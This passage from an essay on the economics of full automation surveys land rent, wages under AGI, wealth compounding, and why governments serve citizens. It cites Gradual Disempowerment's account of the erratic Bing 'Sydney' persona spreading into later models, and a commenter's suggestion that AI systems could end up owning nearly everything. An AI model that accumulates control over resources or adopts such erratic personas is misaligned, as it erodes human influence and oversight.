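Rearranged, this gives p × s = (β / γ) × z, so each person's spending on land is a constant times the resource that person consumes directly. Adding up everyone in the economy gives the expenditure condition:

total rent on land = (β / γ) × (M − qX)

In an example economy with 10 units of the resource and equal weights, β / γ is 1. At first the automated good costs 1 and people buy 6 units of it. Then its price falls by 90%.

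| Price of the automated good | Quantity bought | Resources it uses | Total rent on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 2 |

If people buy only 10 units at the new price, spending on automated goods falls from 6 to 1 and rent rises from 4 to 9, although the land hasn't changed. Rent can reach 9 in an economy with 10 units of resources because paying it uses up no resources; the money passes from tenants to owners, who spend it again.

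If demand rises to 60 units, it uses up the whole saving and rent stays at 4. If people buy 80 units, rent falls to 2, because the automated sector uses resources that would otherwise have gone into bids for land. A low price for machine-made goods is therefore not enough to raise rents.

Song places the turning point at ρ = 1, where ρ (rho) is the percentage by which the value of an extra automated good falls when people have one percent more of such goods. Rent rises with automation if ρ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Trammell uses an equivalent threshold in his essay for Forethought, arguing that once a machine-made good is plentiful enough, the value of an extra unit falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles.

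When something gets cheaper, people can use much more of it and still have a larger share of their income left for other things. In Britain, even if spending on light doubled after 1800, incomes rose so much faster that lighting's share of income fell by almost nine tenths.

The condition also helps explain the rent on compute. Song simulates a fixed stock of chips that can do more and more work. When demand for that work stays the same, the rent on the chips drops from 64 units to almost nothing. In another simulation, people always want more than the chips can deliver, and the rent rises from 446 units to 607. The rise in H100 prices suggests that AI companies are currently in the second situation. That would change if better software let the existing chips meet all the demand.

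The simple model has only one fixed good, allows no extra building on the land, and assumes competitive prices. Song used AI tools extensively to write the paper and says its proofs still need a final check by hand, but the derivation of the expenditure condition takes only the few lines above. The condition's main weakness in practice is that nobody knows ρ for goods that do not exist yet.

### Would people spend their savings on one another?

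Imas and Trammell disagree about what richer people would spend their money on. Imas expects them to shift their spending towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes care, teaching, hospitality and craft. Trammell expects them to keep spending most of their money on new machine-made goods.

Imas's most direct evidence is an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for physical art prints. Different groups were told that either a person or AI had made the print, and that it was either the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy rather than one of 500 raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. Imas concludes that people see anything AI has made as reproducible, however few copies exist.

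Imas's essay doesn't give the number of participants or the size of their bids. He later told Patel that the number of copies had made "no difference" to the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21 percent. In both versions, exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work, but neither shows how much of their income people would spend on human work.

Other studies find a preference for human work, at least in what people say. In research that Columbia Business School described in 2023, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 percent below art labelled as human-made. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI label lowered people's ratings even when they said they could not tell the works apart. The premium therefore depends on buyers knowing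 who made something, and would shrink if machine-made work could pass as human.

What people say may also differ from what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment in which 654 people judged a short story and made choices with real stakes. According to a summary on WordDisk, participants spent as long on the story when it was labeled as AI-written, yet almost 40 percent said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story. The result may not apply to nurses or teachers, but creative work is where one would expect a premium for human work to be easiest to find.

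Imas also points out that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and that the gap was wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer similarly found in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

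Trammell accepts these patterns but doubts that they predict the future. He asked Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist centuries ago wondering what people would buy once machines did most of the work. The economist might have predicted that everyone would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, telephones and antibiotics, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet society is now hundreds of times richer and spends almost nothing on them.

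Live music illustrates his point about scale. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites the concert company Live Nation as a sign that people now pay for human moments. In 2025, 159 million fans attended its shows and its revenue passed $25 billion. But that worldwide revenue is less than 0.1% of American GDP.

Imas replies that performers are the wrong example. The sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans, about three in ten workers. This figure is better read as an upper limit on today's relational sector, because many patients want a nurse who is skilled and available, and only humans currently are. We don't know how many would still pay for a human if a machine were equally good. Imas says economists lack the data, and proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each part of it.

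The disagreement is about how fast new products arrive. Suppose a household has an income of £100, wants only £10 worth of each kind of machine-made good, and spends the rest on human services. With five kinds available, it spends £50 on goods and £50 on services. If its income rises to £1,000 while the number of kinds only doubles, it has £900 left for services, or 90 percent of its income. If there are 95 kinds by then, it has only £50 left, or 5 percent.

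The long historical record supports Trammell more in this argument about the share of spending, because inventors have kept finding new things to sell, and AI would probably help them do it faster. Trammell also argues that many things besides human work will stay in limited supply and compete for the same money. Imas's narrower claim, that much human work would survive, is easier to defend, because even 5 percent of spending in a very rich economy could be a large sum.

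### Can people ever have enough?

People can have enough of a particular good. In the podcast interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas says that a third ice cream makes him worse off. He doubts the same is true of status, exclusivity or meaning, though he calls this a conjecture. His hosts suggest that a perfect virtual world might satisfy a rich person completely, with artificial characters to admire their possessions. Imas replies that people evolved to seek other humans' approval, which is plausible but hard to test before such a world exists.

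People who have everything they want for themselves may still want resources for larger projects. One host, Andrey Fradkin, mentioned exploring the universe, which could use any amount of energy and material. Patel observes that the richest people already prefer to let their companies grow rather than spend the money on themselves.

Trammell infers from this that people who never tire of what machines can make would own most of the wealth over time, because they have more reason to save than people who do tire of it. Their wants would determine most of what the economy produced. Imas objects that investment would earn less if most people had enough machine-made goods, and that the rich would then consume more. Either way, an economy could have unlimited demand even if most of its members were content.

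None of this rules out post-scarcity in the sense of cheap essentials for everyone. That requires only that people can have enough food, medicine and shelter, and most wants for these things are limited.

### Would money and prices disappear?

Some prices would disappear. When a good is worth less than the cost of charging for it, sellers tend to give it away or charge a flat fee, as many water companies do. The same could happen with food, clothes and everyday software.

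Musk's suggestion that money might not matter fails for anything that stays scarce. If 50 families want the same house by the sea, someone has to decide which family gets it. Song argues that money would still be useful for deciding this, because it puts a price on whatever remains scarce.

A society could allocate scarce things by queue, lottery or a ration of points instead of a market. Suppose two people have equal points for a lakeside cabin and get five weeks each out of ten. One loves the lake, while the other would rather trade three of those weeks for piano lessons. Both are worse off if the rules forbid the trade, but if people can trade points freely, the points become money. A market, however, might give all ten weeks to whoever inherited more, so Song finds that neither method is always better.

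Producers would also need something like prices. A tonne of copper used in a power line cannot be used in a motor, so somebody has to compare the two uses. An AI planner could do this without banknotes, but it would still have to value copper in terms of the other things the economy could make.

A household might one day get its food, clothes and software almost free but still need money for a home near relatives, a human carer or a large amount of computing.

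## If machines did the work, who would receive the income?

Most households pay for housing and other scarce goods out of wages. If machines could do all the work, households would depend on their own property, transfers from governments or other people, and any wages employers still paid. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled wages in such an economy, and Phil Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have asked what would happen to wealth.

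### Why machines would take over every bottleneck

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI exists, so that a finite amount of compute can do any job. He counts the energy and machinery needed for physical jobs as compute, and assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can keep rising only when people or machines do more and more of that work, or when its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed forever while the rest of the economy grows, and its price still settles at a finite level. He suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps his own profession, academic economics, as examples.

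One argument that people could keep some bottlenecks for themselves relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one of them is better at everything. People could likewise trade with the data centres as if they were a foreign country, and specialise in, say, nursing.

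Restrepo replies that this arrangement would become more lopsided as compute grew, because a fixed number of people can provide only so much nursing while machines would produce more and more of everything else. The price of nursing would rise until firms could earn more by using compute for nursing than for anything else, and they would then automate it. The same would happen to every other bottleneck. Only supplementary work could stay entirely human, because its price might never rise enough to make automation worthwhile.

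### A small economy with two tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two tasks, design and care. Its output is the square root of the product of design and care, so it needs both. A worker can do one unit of either task. A machine needs one unit of compute for a unit of design and four for a unit of care. In a competitive market, each worker's pay equals what that worker adds to output.

| Units of compute | What machines do | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
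|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | 100 percent |
| 100 | All design | 100 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 400 | All design | 200 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 3,600 | All design, most care | 1,000 | 1 | 10 percent |
| 39,600 | All design, nearly all care | 10,000 | 1 | 1 percent |

Pay doubles as compute grows from 100 to 400 units, because machines make design plentiful while only people provide care. At 400 units, design is so plentiful that adding four more units of compute to care would raise output at least as much as adding them to design. Firms therefore start to automate care too. From then on, a worker is worth exactly as much as four units of compute, and pay stops rising.

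As long as only people do care work, output is √(100 × compute), so extra compute makes every worker more productive. Once machines do both tasks, output is (compute + 400) / 4. Compute and labour now add instead of multiplying, so each worker contributes 1 to output however much compute there is. With 39,600 units of compute, output would fall by only half a percent if half the workers stopped working, which is what Restrepo means by his title.

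If all work is a bottleneck, his general result is:

Y = A × (Q + cH)

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Pay per worker is A × c, and labour's share of income is cH / (Q + cH), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than A × c, since firms would otherwise buy the compute to replace them.

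The labour share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, a 2023 figure. By those estimates, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. But software may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case the labour share would fall sooner.

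Wages could also keep rising. If compute also does scientific research in Restrepo's model, better technology raises the output of people and machines in the same proportion, so wages rise with it. But the amount of compute is growing too, so total output grows faster than wages, and labour's share of income still goes to zero.

### Could people live on the wages?

Restrepo proves that if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group cannot earn less after AGI than they did before any automation. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. In the two-task economy, the 100 workers could always go back to earning 0.5 each.

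As Restrepo acknowledges, the proof fails if production also needs something like land. Farmers in the zone without AI would have to outbid the owners of data centres and solar farms for their fields. He can still show that wages and land rents together would not fall, but this does not help a worker who rents land instead of owning it.

The central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion* works out at about $3,300 of server for each office worker replaced. If servers lasted three years and sold at that price, competition would cap pay for computer work at about $1,100 a year plus electricity and interest. Someone could live on that only if prices fell about as far as wages. Food and clothing prices might fall nearly that far, but the average new American house would still cost about $112,000 after the most generous savings considered earlier. Buying it would take about a century of such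 pay, while buying today's house takes less than ten years of a $70,000 salary.

Restrepo's guarantee also compares the future with an economy that has no automation. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from completing it. Suppose the two-task economy already has 3,600 units of compute when someone discovers how to automate care. Output rises from 600 to 1,000, but each carer's wage falls by two thirds, from 3 to 1, which is still twice the original wage.

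Restrepo's own analysis allows for such drops. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, total wages rise smoothly, though workers in particular jobs may earn less for a while. If the obstacle is instead a lack of algorithms, one discovery can suddenly cut a whole profession's pay.

Thompson and colleagues have other doubts about the model. They argue that no amount of compute could replace a runner, because people don't watch athletics merely to see how fast something can cover 100 metres. They concede that output could keep expanding if machines did enough other tasks, but scarce materials such as rare earths could stop that growth. Compute might also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

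*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would have a lasting role in setting goals, verifying results and accepting liability, because AI agents working without enough human checking would produce output that looks useful but damages the economy. This is a good reason to expect human jobs while AI is unreliable. It contradicts Restrepo's conclusion only if AI never learns to check work as well as people do, because otherwise machines could take over that bottleneck too.

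### Why fortunes used to limit themselves

A falling labour share would matter much less if everyone owned the same number of machines. In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but would be right about a fully automated future.

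When the rich bought more machines, each new one earned less, because there were only so many people to run them. If doubling the number of machines cuts what each one earns by 60 percent, their owners together earn 20 percent less than before. Workers became more valuable because they had more equipment to use, so accumulating capital tended to raise wages and reduce the return on further saving. Inequality could still grow for other reasons, but any inequality caused by accumulation alone corrected itself.

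There is fairly strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this for the United States. In developed countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, although the capital stock has grown enormously. The share has risen recently, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise came from housing and firms' mark-ups over cost rather than productive machinery.

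Full automation would end this correction, because robots would not need human operators. The return on capital would stay high, saving would no longer push up wages, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners.

### Who owns the machines now?

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient. It is the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average amount per person. It is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything. In a village of ten people where one person owns all the land, it is 0.9.

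According to Trammell and Patel, the US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, citing a report by the bank UBS that has since gone offline, so the second decimal place of the wealth figure is not very reliable. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets.

If all income came from capital and everybody's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect company shares to gain more from automation than ordinary houses, which make up much of what poorer families own. Share ownership is far more concentrated than wealth in general.

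| Americans, ranked by wealth | Percentage of all household-owned public shares, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54 |
| Next 9 percent | 39 |
| Next 40 percent | 6 |
| Poorest 50 percent | 1 |

These figures give a coefficient of 0.90 even if everyone within each group owns the same amount. The true figure is probably higher, because ownership within the richest 1 percent is also very unequal.

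### How small differences compound

This inequality would be extreme but stable if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect neither condition to hold. Rich people have historically saved more, and large investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Private companies held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

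Suppose one family owns £100,000, earns 10 percent a year on it and saves half of what it earns. A richer family owns £1 million, earns 12 percent and saves four fifths. Nobody works, and the returns never fall.

| | Poorer family | Richer family |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | £100,000 | £1 million |
| Wealth after 50 years | £1.15 million | £98 million |
| Yearly spending at the start | £5,000 | £24,000 |
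| Yearly spending after 50 years | £57,000 | £2.3 million |

The richer family starts with 10 times as much wealth as the poorer one and ends with 85 times as much. The poorer family also ends up more than 11 times as wealthy as it was. A family that started with nothing would still have nothing, because it would have no wages to save from. Young people today can build wealth by working, but under full automation they would have to inherit it or receive it as a gift.

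Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. For capital to outgrow labour without limit, the return on one more machine must always cover the machine's loss of value plus the return savers want for waiting. AI chips lose value quickly because progress makes them obsolete. If they lose 30 percent a year and savers want 3 percent, each new machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If land or energy ever pushed the return below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies a similar threshold, beyond which income from machines generates enough saving to sustain further automation.

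Albrecht is right that full automation doesn't guarantee endless accumulation, but obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks. An old chip loses value because a better one costs less, but the old chip still works, and the same savings now buy more computing. Land and energy are more serious limits. Even if accumulation stopped at a capital share of 80 percent, labour would receive only a fifth of income, and ownership of capital would matter far more than it does today.

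### Countries that have little except labour

Trammell and Patel say that the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Poor countries had plenty of workers and little equipment, so importing machines and know-how raised their output quickly. If machines could run without workers, a large workforce would not attract investment, and each country's income would depend mainly on how much capital its people already owned. Poor countries could still grow as fast as rich ones, but they would stop catching up.

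*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) considers a worse possibility, in which poor countries become poorer in absolute terms. Suppose the world produces 100 units of goods, labour receives 60 percent of them, and one country supplies a tenth of the labour and owns no capital. That country receives 6 units. A new technology then raises world output by 20 percent, to 120 units, but cuts labour's share to 40 percent, so the country's income falls by 20 percent, to 4.8 units. A government could compensate the losers if they lived in the same country as the winners, but there is no world government to compensate them across borders.

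Buying AI from abroad could cause a similar loss. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models an economy that imports AI agents to do some of its tasks. National consumption falls in some of the cases but not in others, depending partly on how far wages can adjust before people start working fewer paid hours.

Natural resources would help some countries, such as the Gulf states, whose oil is attracting data centres. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5 percent, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI may reduce demand for some resources by helping firms use them more efficiently. In the very long run, resources could become much more valuable, since the number of machines can keep growing while the amount of land stays fixed.

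A poor country could also save heavily and buy shares in foreign companies while its workers still earned wages. Robot factories might move there, since they could operate anywhere, but most of the profits would go abroad if foreigners owned the factories. Korinek and Stiglitz put more hope in technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, especially in farming and services. This could let poor countries keep catching up with rich ones for as long as automation was incomplete. They expect outcomes to differ between countries, and think China may already have changed its economy enough to be among the winners.

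### Would the early owners keep their lead?

New fortunes have often overtaken old ones. Trammell and Patel accept that founders of young companies currently take much wealth from established investors. Inventors of a new technology often profit less than the firms that use it, as happened with railways. The list of the richest people could therefore change completely during the transition to full automation. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end afterwards, because the entrepreneurs would then be AI systems that somebody owned.

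Large families also break up fortunes, but this would work less well with high returns. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers what happens if every heir has four children. In the past, this could make a tycoon's descendants middle class within a few generations. But the richer family's wealth in the example grows almost sixteenfold in 30 years, so each of four children would receive nearly four times what their parent had started with.

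The most uncertain assumption is that property rights would survive. Trammell and Patel assume that owners keep their claims for generations and that governments do not redistribute much. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in a technology newsletter, calls it odd to imagine machines that can do everything in a world still governed by the property laws of 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is fairly likely that voters would tax the fortunes of people who had stopped contributing anything. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay suggests that AI systems would end up owning nearly everything because they would be better informed than any human investor.

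These are reasons to doubt that today's rich will own most of the wealth in the distant future. They don't show that ownership would become more equal, because a new elite, a government or the AI systems themselves could replace the old owners. Trammell and Patel's argument is best read as a claim about what compounding would do if the law protected existing claims and nobody intervened.

### Richer in goods, poorer in comparison

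Being able to produce enough for everyone does not give everyone a claim to it. Stratechery asks why it should matter who owns the robots if every material wish is already met, but it does not follow that everyone can have everything just because AI can do everything. A sixfold fall in prices lets an income of £1,000 buy what used to cost £6,000, but it does not help someone with no income.

A rich enough society could provide for everyone with a small share of its output. If output per person rose tenfold, a tenth of it, divided equally, would give everyone today's average income. The rest could be divided as unequally as Trammell and Patel fear without leaving anyone poor by present standards. Markets alone would not produce this distribution, so it would require taxes, public ownership or charity.

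Total wages might also rise even as labour's share of income fell. If that share dropped from 60 percent to 5 percent while output grew twentyfold, total wages would rise by two thirds. Trammell and Patel themselves say that absolute wages could be very high under full automation. In a later essay for Forethought, Trammell argues that having many capable robots would not necessarily make labour's share collapse, because relational goods would still need people. Restrepo's ceiling on pay would not apply where buyers refused any machine substitute. But the money would go to people whose company or skill others wanted, and there might be few of them.

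Stratechery treats the remaining worry about inequality largely as envy, and points out that people judge their lives by comparison with others. Envy is part of it, but relative income also decides who gets the things that machines cannot make more of. After 50 years, the poorer family in the example could buy eleven times as many machine-made goods as at the start. But if both families wanted the same house by the sea, the poorer one would be bidding against a family with 85 times its wealth, up from ten times.

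## Would governments still serve citizens whose work they no longer need?

If machines did the work and their owners received nearly all the income, most people could live well only if governments taxed the owners and passed on some of the money. Governments already redistribute a great deal. Social scientists disagree about why, and the answer matters because full automation would remove some of the possible reasons but not others.

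### The vote as a credible promise

In the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to poorer people, who could then use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this mainly to avoid revolution. An elite facing riots could promise to help the poor, but it would have little reason to continue once the riots ended. The vote made the promise believable because poorer voters could keep taxing the rich even when there was no longer a threat of revolution.

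To see how their model works, suppose 90 percent of people are poor and earn 40 a year each, while average income is 100. Taxes can take at most 30 percent of income, because at higher rates the rich would switch to activities the state can't tax. A revolution would destroy 55 percent of the economy and divide the rest among the poor. The poor can revolt only in dangerous years, such as during a slump, and an elite that keeps power shares its income only in those years. People value income received next year at 90 percent of the same income received this year.

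| What happens in a dangerous year | Average yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite never shares anything | 40 |
| The elite shares in dangerous years, which are one in five | 45 |
| Revolution | 50 |
| The elite shares in dangerous years, which are four in five | 55 |
| The poor get the vote | 58 |

If years when citizens could revolt are rare, temporary help is worth less to them than a revolution, so only giving them the vote prevents one. If such years are common, temporary help is enough. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

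British history fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, who introduced the reform bill of 1831 after two decades of unrest, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War also contributed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry between parties and pressure from the middle class probably mattered too, especially in extending the vote to women.

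This model holds even if the elite need no one's labour. Mass unemployment would make revolt more attractive, since the poor would have less to lose. Automated police and soldiers are the greater danger, because if they made revolt hopeless, the elite in the model would offer neither help nor the vote. Owners might also be able to disable captured machines remotely, leaving rebels with little to share.

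### Taxes in return for representation

Another theory traces representation to rulers' need for money. Monarchs in early modern Europe gave up some of their authority to parliaments so that they could raise new taxes, according to *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (Ross, 2004). *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) adds that a government's need for revenue gives more control over policy to groups that can more easily escape the tax. For example, merchants who could move their goods abroad had a stronger position than farmers tied to their land.

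Under full automation, governments would have to raise most of their revenue from the owners of machines. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that AI companies can avoid tax by moving their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that such companies would gain influence as workers lost it. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that AI's demand for computing has already concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in shaping its own regulation.

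Taxing the recipients of a basic income would not restore the leverage citizens had when the government depended on taxes from their work. A government that pays someone £1,000 and takes back £200 is still £800 worse off, so the recipient cannot threaten it by refusing to pay.

The historical theory has critics. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and began as a legal obligation rather than a right. The political scientist John Waterbury, quoted in Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), says that heavy taxation in the Middle East has caused revolts but little pressure for democracy. If the critics are right, people could stop paying income tax without losing their representation.

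### How many supporters does a ruler need?

A third theory starts from the number of supporters a leader needs. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) call these supporters the winning coalition. A dictator who needs 1,000 people can buy their loyalty for £1 million each, or £1 billion in total. A government that needs ten million voters could give each of them only £100 for the same money, so it does better to build hospitals that everyone can use.

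Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add revenue that requires little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. A leader's budget is then:

R + N × r × φ(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

The left-hand side is revenue. R is revenue that requires little work from citizens, N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, g. Public goods include healthcare, free speech and freedom of assembly. On the right-hand side, p is the price of public goods, W is the size of the winning coalition, and z is the private reward for each member.

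A ruler who closes schools or newspapers normally loses tax revenue because citizens become less productive. As machines replace workers, the ruler's revenue depends less on citizens' productivity and more on other sources, so this loss almost disappears. Free speech and assembly also help people organise a revolt, which gives an insecure ruler another reason to restrict these freedoms.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on data for many countries. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with plenty of unearned revenue cut public goods and tended to become more authoritarian, while those without it provided more public goods and democratised. But their theory predicts the harmful response only where the winning coalition is small. Leaders who depend on a large coalition have to spend much of the extra money on the public.

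The theory therefore gives different forecasts for autocracies and democracies. An autocrat with robot soldiers could do without many of today's generals and officers, so the coalition would shrink. In a democracy, election law sets the size of the coalition. Automation does not change that law, but leaders with large unearned revenues have more to gain from changing it. The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the statistical method behind its best-known tests omits relevant variables, which biases the results.

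### The intelligence curse

Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slow growth, poverty or bad government. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AGI would have a similar effect on almost every country.

Drago and Laine assume that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can remove leaders through elections or revolt. This broadly matches the three theories, though it leaves out moral conviction, which Drago and Laine mention elsewhere but consider less dependable.

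Drago and Laine next assume that AI will do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people. Educating a child would then no longer raise anyone's revenue. They argue that even if parents still wanted human teachers, no powerful organisation would have a financial reason to pay for the school. That follows if full automation arrives, though parents could still use their votes to demand schools.

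Governments would depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their products. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets become more like those of oil states. They also argue that AI would have a stronger effect than oil because it could replace soldiers and officials and would never run out.

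They add that a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. The Y = AK economy described earlier illustrates how far. If it invests a quarter of its output and grows by 30 percent a year, diverting a fifth of that investment to its citizens cuts growth to 23 percent. After ten years, a rival that shared nothing would be 1.7 times as large. But both economies also consume three quarters of their output, so a government could pay for the transfers by taxing the owners' consumption instead, with no loss of growth. Competition would force governments to abandon their citizens only if those governments were already investing almost everything they could.

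The weakest step in Drago and Laine's argument is the claim that people who lose their economic value will also lose their political protection. Of the two reasons they give for caring about people, automation directly removes only the financial one. They recognise this, and name strong democratic institutions as one way to break the curse. Their argument is therefore much more persuasive about autocracies than about established democracies.

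### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that democratic institutions might survive in form but stop working. This could happen without anyone plotting against anyone else or any AI system disobeying its instructions.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought to function. As AI takes over that work, the paper argues, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate efforts to steer these systems also become less effective.

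American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Firms make what ordinary people want largely because wages give those people money to spend. If those wages disappeared, firms would increasingly produce for other buyers, possibly including AI systems that control resources. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment requires far weaker assumptions than absolute disempowerment does.

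Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human believers to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most stories and arguments, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it ruined. The paper's example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and online posts about it became part of the training data for later models, and some of those models behave similarly with little prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread through machines, but the harm was small, and people did much of the spreading.

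States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff the government. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can ignore or leak an order, but software that reliably followed instructions would do none of these things. If AI also drafted and interpreted most laws, voters might find it hard to understand what their government was doing, let alone change it.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the obvious reply that each system could correct the others. They answer that a correction can move the problem elsewhere:

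- If the state replaces lost wages with transfers, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
- If the state regulates AI-made media to protect voters, it gains control over what voters hear.
- If voters get more direct power over the state, anyone who can manipulate public opinion gains power too.

AI companies could use their profits to influence politics and culture, so if the economy stopped serving people, politics and culture would be more likely to stop serving them too. Suppose each of the three had a 20 percent chance of failing in this way. If the risks were independent, the chance of all three failing would be less than 1 percent. If one failure always caused the others, it would be 20 percent. Nobody knows how close the true relationship is to either extreme.

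The paper shows that influence between these systems can do harm, but not that harmful influence usually prevails. It cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. Yet governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in many places, and far fewer people in rich countries smoke now. People whose incomes did not depend on tobacco led much of the campaign against smoking, and it is unclear who would fill that role if nearly all income came from AI.

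*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause before full automation would leave people with valuable work and give institutions time to adapt. This would delay the problem, but it would return if progress resumed. A more serious difficulty, which Kulveit and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that we have never seen a society that did not need people. The nearest examples are countries whose governments are funded mainly by oil.

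### Does oil make countries less democratic?

In the classic statistical test, published in 2001, Ross compared the democracy scores of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 with their oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He adjusted for income, the share of Muslims in the population, OECD membership and how democratic each country already was. He found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East, and that other minerals had a similar effect.

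He also examined three possible explanations and found some support for each. The first, which he calls the rentier effect, is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. The name comes from the term "rentier state", which means a state funded mainly by income from resources or assets rather than by taxes on its people's work. The second is that these governments can pay for more police and soldiers. The third is that oil can make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that usually accompany democracy. AI could strengthen all three effects.

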